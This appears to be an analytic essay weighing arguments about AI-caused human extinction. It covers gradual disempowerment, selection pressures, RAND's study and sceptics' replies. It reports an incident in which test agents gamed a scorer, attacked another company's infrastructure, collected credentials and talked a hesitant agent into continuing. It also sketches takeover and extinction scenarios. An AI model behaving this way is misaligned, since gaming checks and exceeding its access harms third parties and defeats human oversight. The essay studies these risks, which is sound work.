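The incident supports the claim that training doesn't reliably set an AI's goals. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that would attack another company to pass a test. But the training rewarded something close to passing tests, so the incident isn't evidence that training produces goals utterly foreign to the AI's makers. The setting also mattered a lot. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software that surround ordinary ChatGPT, its tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold.

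The claim about resources also has support. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group. Greenblatt reports that agents also recruited "sacrificial" colleagues, which deliberately ended their own runs to send back information about the scorer. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which treats survival as a means to a goal rather than an instinct. Here the agents expected to serve the goal better by stopping, so we shouldn't expect every misaligned AI to resist being switched off.

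The incident provides almost no evidence about whether an AI would kill people. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. The agents also got in one another's way, and OpenAI was able to stop the test and quarantine the main model, so the incident can't show what would happen with an AI that people couldn't shut down.

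The delay is more worrying. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month, but OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. It says that its present monitoring system would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running on these tests. The outside investigators didn't check that claim or the hundredfold reduction, and nearly all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem is common, although this case was extreme.

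### From a takeover to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, though they can't say exactly how. They don't see this as a weakness in their argument, because a beginner can be sure of losing to a top chess program without knowing which moves will lead to the loss. Their claim about who would win a conflict is narrower than Sutton's claim that intelligence always gathers power.

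But chess players start with equal pieces, while people would start with all the armies, power stations and off switches. Even a brilliant plan also takes time and physical work to carry out. The best reply is that people would already have given the AI much of what it needed. A company that wants an AI to run its business has to let it deal with money, suppliers and staff, and staff often follow instructions without asking who wrote them. People also disagree about whether any amount of cleverness would be enough to kill everyone.

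Other AIs might also defend us, and the Hugging Face agents offer a little evidence for and against this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. An AI that another AI can persuade so easily wouldn't protect us much. But some agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI says some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

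If an AI did win, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would keep expanding, because a goal such as making as much of something as possible can never be completed. Its power stations and factories would eventually take the land and change the climate that people depend on. People have wiped out many species in this way without hating them. The AI would also have reason to act against people, because they could build a rival superintelligence.

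This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. An AI would need power over people to stop them from building a rival, but it wouldn't need to kill them. Even slight concern for people might lead it to spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers would have to instil that concern, and that if training can't reliably instil the goals they want, it can't reliably instil a little kindness either. That is a fair answer to the point about concern, but extinction as a side effect also requires an AI whose aims are both unlimited and indifferent to people. An AI with modest aims might seize control and then leave most of the planet alone, which would be machine rule rather than extinction.

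Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 81% for the whole chain. At 80% per step the result is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%. These figures are made up, but they show how two people could find every step plausible and still disagree widely about the danger.

### Losing influence without a takeover

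Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose everything even if no AI ever rebelled. Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence step by step as machines replace them in work, government and culture. The argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, money and cooperation.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything institutions need from them.
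3. Competition pushes firms and governments to use AI in place of people, even for decisions.
4. Institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them.
5. In the end people can't obtain even the basic necessities.

Being useful earns people wages, which give firms a reason to produce what people want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour. A nurse can buy coffee because a hospital pays her to work, and farmers grow coffee because people like her can buy it. If AI did both jobs, wages would no longer tie what the economy produces to what people want. Firms would earn more by supplying whoever had the money, which might increasingly mean other firms run by AI.

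Humans could die out without anyone intending it. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. The shift to AI can also begin before machines can do the work. A student who expects AI to do most legal work in ten years has less reason to study law now, and a shortage of young lawyers then gives firms another reason to automate.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to present governments funded by oil, which need less from their citizens and can listen to them less. Machines could also replace the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that doesn't need its people might neglect them, but the oil states show that this isn't inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, helped by institutions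 it already had, and several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government.

Culture has always needed human minds to carry its ideas, so an ideology that killed everyone who believed it would soon have disappeared. If AI systems can invent ideas and pass them to one another, this limit no longer applies. As a small example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes behaved as a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies can now easily adopt the same character. But people did most of the spreading, because the character amused them, so the case doesn't yet show that a culture can continue without humans.

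People would presumably notice that they were losing influence and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one problem can worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, it would replace lost wages but also make every citizen dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. A country that restricted AI would risk falling behind countries that didn't. These difficulties are serious, but they don't prove that people would fail. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think intervention is still possible, and they suggest measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

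*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. AI needs chip factories, electricity and enforceable contracts. If governments and markets decayed badly enough to threaten human lives, they might also stop supporting AI research, and the decline could end in collapse instead of a machine-only world. For gradual decline to produce a machine-only world, institutions would have to fail people while continuing to work well for machines.

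### Selection among AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to expect that. Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection that Rainey uses, because they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread much more widely than others.

If one AI office assistant is easy to switch off and another is so tied into payroll, email and the door locks that nobody dares to, more of the second kind will be running after a few years. An AI told never to break the law also has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes win the contract. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and adds a subtler case, in which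 an AI helps people build cleverer successors that people understand less well.

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next and doesn't mention genes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures the trait, such as how hard an AI is to switch off, and w is the number of successors the AI leaves. A bar over a letter and E both mean an average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if AIs with more of the trait leave more successors. Δz is the difference in z between an AI and its successors.

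Suppose half of all assistants are easy to switch off and leave 10 copies each, while the other half are hard to switch off and leave 12. The hard ones then make up 12 of every 22 assistants in the next generation, or about 55%. If nothing else changes, they will eventually make up almost the whole population. But people could intervene through the equation's Δz term, which includes anything designers change between versions. If designers made one in every 12 of the hard ones' copies easy to switch off, the share would return to half.

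Selection is easier to resist than Hendrycks's title suggests. People turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals to breed, and customers who want obedient AI could do something similar. Hendrycks replies that customers choose what appears useful to them. When people know less than the AI does, they may reward it for telling them what they want to hear. Designers would also have to correct every generation of AI in every country, while competitors who skipped the corrections might gain an advantage. He thinks unprecedented global coordination could prevent such competition. His argument is strong if competition is fierce and unregulated, but much weaker if a few companies build most of the AI and governments watch them closely.

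### Why a small share isn't extinction

A simple calculation shows how people could become marginal without anyone attacking them. Imagine an economy with two sectors of equal size. People make the decisions in one, which grows by 2% a year. Machines make them in the other, which grows by 5%. After t years the human share of the whole is:

share = 1.02^t / (1.02^t + 1.05^t)

After a century, the human sector has grown about sevenfold and the machine sector about 130-fold, so the human share of the economy has fallen from 50% to about 5%. After two centuries it is about 0.3%. The growth rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody moves money between the sectors, though people who own shares in the machine sector would. But a gap of three percentage points in growth rates isn't unreasonably large, and it is enough to shrink the human sector from half the economy to a small part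 of it within a century.

Nobody in this example has died or even become poorer. If the population stayed the same, the average person in the human sector would be seven times as rich as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say in where the world is going. They contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy.

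The difference between them depends on things that growth can't multiply, such as land. Suppose both sectors spend the same fraction of their income on land, and all land is auctioned every year. The human sector gets half the land at the start but only about 5% after a century, because the machine sector can pay so much more. People could then own seven times as many gadgets but have a tenth as much land for growing food. Better farming might make up for this for a while, but not indefinitely if their share kept falling.

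People can starve even when there is enough food nearby. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed millions, happened because rice prices rose far beyond what many rural workers earned, not because the harvest was exceptionally bad. Markets can therefore price people out of food, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But people who own farms and can defend them don't have to buy food, so they could survive such a famine.

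High prices alone would therefore leave some landowners alive, so human extinction would require something more. The machines, or the institutions they run, could stop respecting human property and take the remaining land. They could also make the whole planet unfit for people, such as through pollution, without noticing or caring. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, but they put far more effort into showing that people would lose influence than that everyone would die. They mention the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good warning to anyone who expects to stay powerful by owning things, though it's also slightly reassuring because the aristocrats survived.

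### How the two routes combine

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could be involved in the deaths of all or almost all humans. Its five categories are based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They cover every possible case because any killing is either intended by someone or not. The paper illustrates each category with a short story.

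| Who intends to kill? | What happens in the story | Do machines keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines outcompete people, farming ends, and most people starve | Yes |
| States | Automated defences turn a dispute into a world war | Left open |
| Institutions | Robotics companies and governments go to war | Left open |
| Individuals | Small groups use AI to plan an attack on everyone | Left open |
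| AI | AI systems take power and later kill the survivors | Yes |

The five stories are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to a machine-only outcome. They aren't forecasts, and some move implausibly fast. In one, robots take over nearly all the remaining economically valuable work in 2030. Machines clearly outlast people in only two of the stories, and in both, the machines already have their own economy by the time people die out. In another, the robotics companies also own robots that mine materials and build more robots, so their machines might survive the war, but the story ends before showing whether they do.

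In the story where AI kills off humanity, it first displaces people gradually. Companies run by AI do better than companies run by people, so people hand more and more decisions to AI. Employees spend their days relaying instructions from machines, and many realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it. Then an AI seizes control of the internet and many of the world's robots, and a war follows. The survivors live pleasantly under the winners until the machines have secretly built a robot workforce and no longer need people.

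Even if loss of control and gradual displacement are each unlikely to cause extinction alone, the combination is still a reason to worry. One difficulty for the loss-of-control argument is explaining how an AI would gain command of factories and armies. Gradual displacement would explain this, because people would have handed them over. Displacement alone would leave people poor and powerless, though alive, but a misaligned AI could then have both the motive and the means to kill them.

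It can also be hard to say whether a disaster was intentional. In the story where nobody intends a massacre, the machines kill violent protesters as pests, and most of humanity then starves. Critch and Tsimerman call the result unintentional because most people starve, but the machines deliberately killed the people who might have prevented it.

They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody is killed. Gradual displacement could plausibly contribute to it, for example if people came to prefer AI companions to partners and children. But extinction this way would be very slow. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and it would take about 33 generations to get from eight billion people to one. At 28 years per generation, that is more than 900 years, so people would have plenty of time to change their minds.

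Because the definition of omnicide says "almost all", a war could fit it and still leave survivors, like the pandemic in Bostrom's example. For humans to die out, someone or something would have to go on killing the survivors or make the Earth uninhabitable for them. A government that had only wanted to defeat its neighbour would have no reason to do either.

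## The case that human extinction through AI is far-fetched

Hunting down the last survivors, or making the whole planet uninhabitable, would be enormously hard. Some sceptics think this difficulty alone makes extinction through AI far-fetched. Others doubt that today's technology will lead to an AI capable of causing extinction, or that an AI would have any reason to kill people. A sceptic can give up one of these doubts and keep the others.

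### Killing most people and killing everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they ignored any disaster that left survivors.

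Killing nearly everyone would not be enough to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be the worst event in human history, but more than 800,000 people would survive it, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8.3 billion people to 8,300, a disease would have to kill 99.9999% of them. Each additional nine in that percentage is harder to achieve because the remaining people are the hardest to reach. Some live on remote islands or are aboard submarines, and others isolated themselves when they first heard of the disease. The disease would also have fewer people left to spread it.

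The RAND team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. An AI might cause a nuclear launch through a role a government had given it in the decision, by deceiving the people who decide, or by breaking into the control systems. But Vermeer expects some people would survive even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the study concluded that there was "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.

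The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. To cause extinction, the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't rule this out or say whether it was likely.

Heating the climate came closest to refuting their hypothesis. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live, and that this is less than the mass of plastic produced every year. That comparison makes the task sound easier than it is, because the world makes far less of these gases than of plastic. *The increasing atmospheric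 burden of the greenhouse gas sulfur hexafluoride* (Simmonds et al., 2020) estimated that the world was releasing about 9,000 tonnes a year of one of the strongest. At that rate, releasing 300 million tonnes would take more than 30,000 years. An AI would need an enormous new chemical industry, and would have to keep people from noticing what it was for. Vermeer's team accepted that such gases could cause extinction but found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

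Several disasters together could do more damage than any one of them. A disease could be less lethal and still lead to extinction if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people had survived. A small population would also be much more vulnerable to the next drought or epidemic, especially if it were scattered in groups of ten.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. The team wrote that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". But Vermeer also writes that it isn't absurd to say AI could one day kill everyone, and that somebody might create an AI with all four capabilities,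 even by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the worst greenhouse gases, watch for new diseases and pay for AI safety research.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the RAND team had no reason to limit a superintelligence to three methods that humans already know. Its better objection is that an AI could gain control by killing relatively few people, then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. Conquerors rarely begin by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

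The occupation of the Netherlands supports this. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which they could hardly have done while they were still fighting the Dutch army. RAND's figures are good evidence that a sudden attack would leave survivors, but much weaker evidence about what an AI could do once it ruled, because it would no longer need to hide its chemical plants and the isolated communities would have nobody to help them. But the Dutch case fits RAND's conclusion about intention, since the occupiers chose to kill the Jews and let most of the population live.

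### Whether the technology leads there

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an AI that suddenly becomes powerful enough to rule. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build useful products with it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Similarly, before a model that passes a medical exam can prescribe drugs, the hospital has to test it on real patients, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

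Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control even if nobody learns how to give an AI exactly the right goals. A company can monitor its AI, limit what each program has access to, and install automatic cut-offs, much as a bank limits how much damage one dishonest clerk can do. This supervision might become a growing share of human work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without the right goals.

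The prediction that AI will be adopted slowly has so far held up best where AI has to handle physical objects. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for bringing Optimus, his company's humanoid robot, to consumers. AI companies themselves have adopted AI much faster. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI systems for parts of their own research. Slow adoption elsewhere also does not protect against an AI that escapes before anyone adopts it, and the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

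The claim about control has weakened more. OpenAI's current monitoring system wasn't running on the tests that led to that attack, and in September 2026 the company disclosed further cases, including an unreleased model that generated instructions to itself to ignore its normal constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that people stopped the July attack and that it did limited damage. But their argument depends on companies using the safeguards they have, and OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, had failed to do so.

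They also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that both predictions have failed or soon will. There is now some direct evidence on persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is very different from helping to release a virus, so the prediction hasn't strictly failed. But persuasion is one of the capabilities that RAND says an AI would need, and it looks easier to achieve than it did in 2025.

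Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the whole approach is wrong. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he still considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. These models produce text one small piece at a time, and LeCun has argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n pieces stays on course is:

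P = (1 − e)^n

If a language model gets one piece in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-piece answer has about a 37% chance of being right, and a 5,000-piece answer has less than a 1% chance. If errors always accumulated this way, language models could never do long tasks reliably.

The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but current models often can, by checking their work, running tests and starting again. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, lists a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, new proofs that AI co-authored the same year, and Claude Mythos, a model that found previously unknown flaws in software. The agents in OpenAI's test spent days trying to fool the scorer. LeCun's argument from accumulating errors is therefore much weaker now. He could reply that these systems are no longer the language models he criticised, because engineers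 have added so much to them, such as outside tools and training by trial and error. That might save his claim, but the systems would be just as dangerous.

LeCun's other argument, that text is a poor way to learn how the physical world works, has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. The delays to household robots are at least consistent with his argument, and they matter here because killing everyone is, according to RAND, largely a physical task.

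Later events have most undermined the claim that AI progress was running out. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* said that language models showed no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, citing OpenAI's modest GPT-4.5 as an example. By September 2026, according to CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, an AI had solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics, though the commentary adds that this isn't the same as surpassing people in every field. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tests the steps from rapid self-improvement to superintelligence to lethal misalignment against the record of 2023 to 2025, and is sceptical. His method is sensible, but his record ends before the July 2026 attack, which is directly relevant to misalignment.

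### Whether an AI would want to

Even a superintelligent AI might have no reason to harm anyone. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, and evolution gave us a survival instinct and a taste for power. AI didn't evolve under that competition, so it needn't have either. On this view, stories about machines that rise up against their makers give the machines human motives. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, likewise traces the fear to our habit of attributing human emotions to machines.

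This objection works against films in which robots hate us, but not against the possibility of an AI that has some other use for the planet. An AI could be deadly without desires, just as smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without wanting anything. Cashmore himself gives a Darwinian version of this reply, in which an AI that modified its own code to compete for resources could come to protect itself without feeling any desire to live.

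Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would die as a side effect of what an AI does, which requires only that the AI be indifferent to them. Bostrom's example is an AI that makes paperclips and eventually turns everything into them, including us.

A professor in Sydney argues in a CNA commentary that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission. Neighbours would object, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers, as people already do with data centres. The argument is partly right, because intelligence alone doesn't overcome that sort of resistance, but courts can stop only those who obey them or can be forced to.

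RAND concludes that extinction would have to be intentional and Soares does not, because they imagine different situations. In RAND's scenarios, people are still in charge and would shut down a chemical industry that was heating the planet to lethal temperatures, so only an AI that meant to kill them would hide the heating. Soares imagines that people can no longer shut anything down, so an AI could overheat the planet without meaning to harm anyone. Indifference is therefore enough for extinction only if people have already lost control. An AI with no human drives might never try to take control, so the motive objection still makes extinction less likely.

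### The argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that people closest to the technology tend to grow more worried as they become more senior. According to Tom's Guide, Coxon's warning had more than 160 million views within days. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and articles in many other outlets then tried to explain what he feared.

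In a CNN analysis that Scripps News republished as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) asked both sides how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, imagined an AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. He noted that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares thought an AI might not need a person's help, because it could use an automated laboratory.

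Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thought they underestimated how hard it is to make a virus. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If this were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He added that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet few people make them because laws and police control the materials.

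CNA's commentary reports that researchers at Stanford used an AI to design 16 new viruses and had a mail-order laboratory make them, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) appears to describe this work. If so, the viruses infect bacteria, not people, and only about one in twenty of the designs worked. Xing is right that most attempts fail, but someone who can order 300 by post doesn't need most of them to succeed. The later steps are harder, because the virus has to spread among people and reach those who are hiding, and designing one that works in a dish does little to solve those problems.

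Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that the controls for nuclear weapons aren't connected to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB stick. Soares answered that he was worried about an AI that could start from almost nothing and make its own weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that needed to take ours.

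The most important reply to the sceptics is that RAND and Xing describe what is difficult for people in the 2020s, which is weak evidence about a system far more capable than any person. Experts have made this mistake before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine, and soon afterwards Leo Szilard, annoyed by a report of the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one writer at MIT Technology Review sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, based on present capabilities. That could be true, but it is weak evidence about what AI could do in 2040.

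The reply works better against some obstacles than others. A cleverer system might work out the order in which to assemble a virus, but if a method needs 300 million tonnes of gas, intelligence can't reduce that quantity. An AI could find a different method that needs less material, but whether one exists is a guess. Rutherford was wrong about the atom, but plenty of clever people were also wrong when they promised perpetual motion.

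Sceptics answer that nobody can test such an argument. Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that they don't turn into religious ones. Whenever a sceptic names an obstacle, Soares can say that a superintelligence would find a way round it, and no experiment on a weaker system could prove him wrong. Xing called this "handwaving". He thinks it is acceptable in a debate, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

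Some sceptical positions are hard to test as well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the complaint that their worldview is almost a tautology. They also tell readers who adopted it after a disappointing AI model that they may have misunderstood it. RAND's hypothesis sets a better example because RAND said in advance what would refute it.

Believers in the danger could do the same for much of their argument. They could say now how well an AI should be able to run a laboratory unaided by 2028, or what fraction of a factory's robots should be built by other robots, and lower their estimates of the danger if progress falls short. Those tests would show whether the early steps are happening, but they couldn't show whether a superintelligence would find a way to kill the last few thousand people, so Khlaaf's complaint still applies to that part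 of the argument.

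## Whether machines could keep going without people

An AI that killed the last few thousand people would still have to take over the work that people do to keep machines running. If everyone died tomorrow, some machines would stop within hours and others over several years, and the outcome would be collapse. RAND listed the ability to keep running without human maintenance as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. A machine-only outcome requires that ability no matter what causes human extinction.

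Self-sufficiency is hard to reach because the parts of an industrial economy depend on one another. Robots need chips, chip factories need electricity, power stations need copper, and copper mines need robots. If only people could do even one essential task, the whole economy would eventually stop without them.

### What people still do for machines

| Task | What machines already do | What people do in 2026 |
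|---|---|---|
| Generate power | Balance supply and demand; run solar farms for long periods unattended | Refuel reactors, replace transformers, repair lines after storms. A typical American nuclear plant employs 500 to 800 people |
| Mine and refine | Drive the trucks and trains at some iron mines in Western Australia | Repair those vehicles, set explosives, maintain smelters, and operate most of the world's other mines |
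| Make chips | Carry silicon wafers between tools and process them | Install, adjust and repair the tools, and work out why some chips fail |
| Build and repair robots | Cut, weld and paint parts | Do most of the wiring and final assembly, and nearly all repairs |
| Maintain networks | Send data by another route when a cable breaks | Replace equipment and crew the ships that repair 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year |

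Most power grids would probably fail within days of everyone's death, because gas and coal plants need steady deliveries of fuel. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives some idea of how fast the computers inside would break down. While training a model on 16,384 graphics chips, Meta recorded more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost about 8% of its chips each year and half of them in about eight years. This may be too pessimistic, because many faults clear after a restart, but a broken cooling pump could stop the whole building much sooner.

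### From quartz to a running data centre

Replacing those chips is probably the hardest thing a machine civilisation would have to do. Miners dig up quartz, and furnace crews heat it with carbon to remove the oxygen, which leaves silicon that is about 98% or 99% pure. Chips need silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion, so a chemical plant converts it into a volatile compound, distils that, and turns it back into solid silicon. Another company melts the purified silicon in a crucible, slowly pulls out a single large crystal, and saws it into thin wafers.

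The crucibles need exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from around one small town, Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, the mines shut down, and people had to restore power and clear roads before normal shipments could resume.

The wafers then go to a fabrication plant, or fab. In an advanced fab, each wafer goes through a thousand or more steps over about three months, as machines add thin layers of material, print patterns on them and etch away parts of them. Carriers on overhead tracks move the wafers, and in normal operation hardly anyone touches them. Technicians still replace worn parts all the time, and when the share of working chips falls, engineers have to find out whether the cause is a contaminated gas, a slightly misaligned tool or something nobody has seen before.

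Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce ultraviolet light, which extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus. ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers, and its engineers work in customers' factories to keep the machines running. A self-sufficient civilisation would have to build and run these machines, and make the tools that polish their mirrors.

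Other plants cut the wafers into chips, test them, connect them to memory chips from a different manufacturer and mount them on circuit boards. Workers then assemble the boards into servers. At the data centre, electricians connect the power, plumbers install the cooling pipes, and technicians stay on to replace whatever breaks.

Much of the knowledge involved isn't in any manual. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. A robot that had read every TSMC manual would probably have had trouble too. But once one robot learned the job, thousands of others could copy the skill.

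Machines might also manage with less advanced chips. Older fabs use simpler machines to print circuits, and a robot could run on their chips if it could still function when it computed more slowly or used more electricity. But a fab from the 1990s still needed very pure silicon, special gases and precise lenses, so using older technology would make each stage of production easier without removing any of the main ones.

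### General-purpose robots in 2026

About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Most repeat preprogrammed movements. Replacing technicians and plumbers would require robots that can handle unfamiliar jobs.

Newer robots, which learn their movements from examples, do very well at a single task in a fixed place. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports one maker's claim that its robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer. Another company's robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, as long as the product and the type of fabric stay the same. That company's general manager says such robots are still "unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

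At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, humanoid robots load parts with more than 98% success, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps first, and they take 35 to 40 seconds for a job that a skilled worker does in about 15. At 40 seconds each, one robot would handle 720 parts in an eight-hour shift and fail with up to 14 of them. A worker nearby could easily pick up a dropped part, but in an empty factory one jammed part could stop the line. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, is 30% to 50% as productive as a person and also needs a person to change its hands when it changes tasks.

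Robots do much worse in unfamiliar places. In September 2026 the American company Figure published results from 30 homes where its humanoids had never trained. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole task in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, but success rates were no higher on an independent test. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes an AI model that controlled a real robot on 11 tabletop tasks from the public RoboChallenge test and succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.7% for an earlier model, π0.5.

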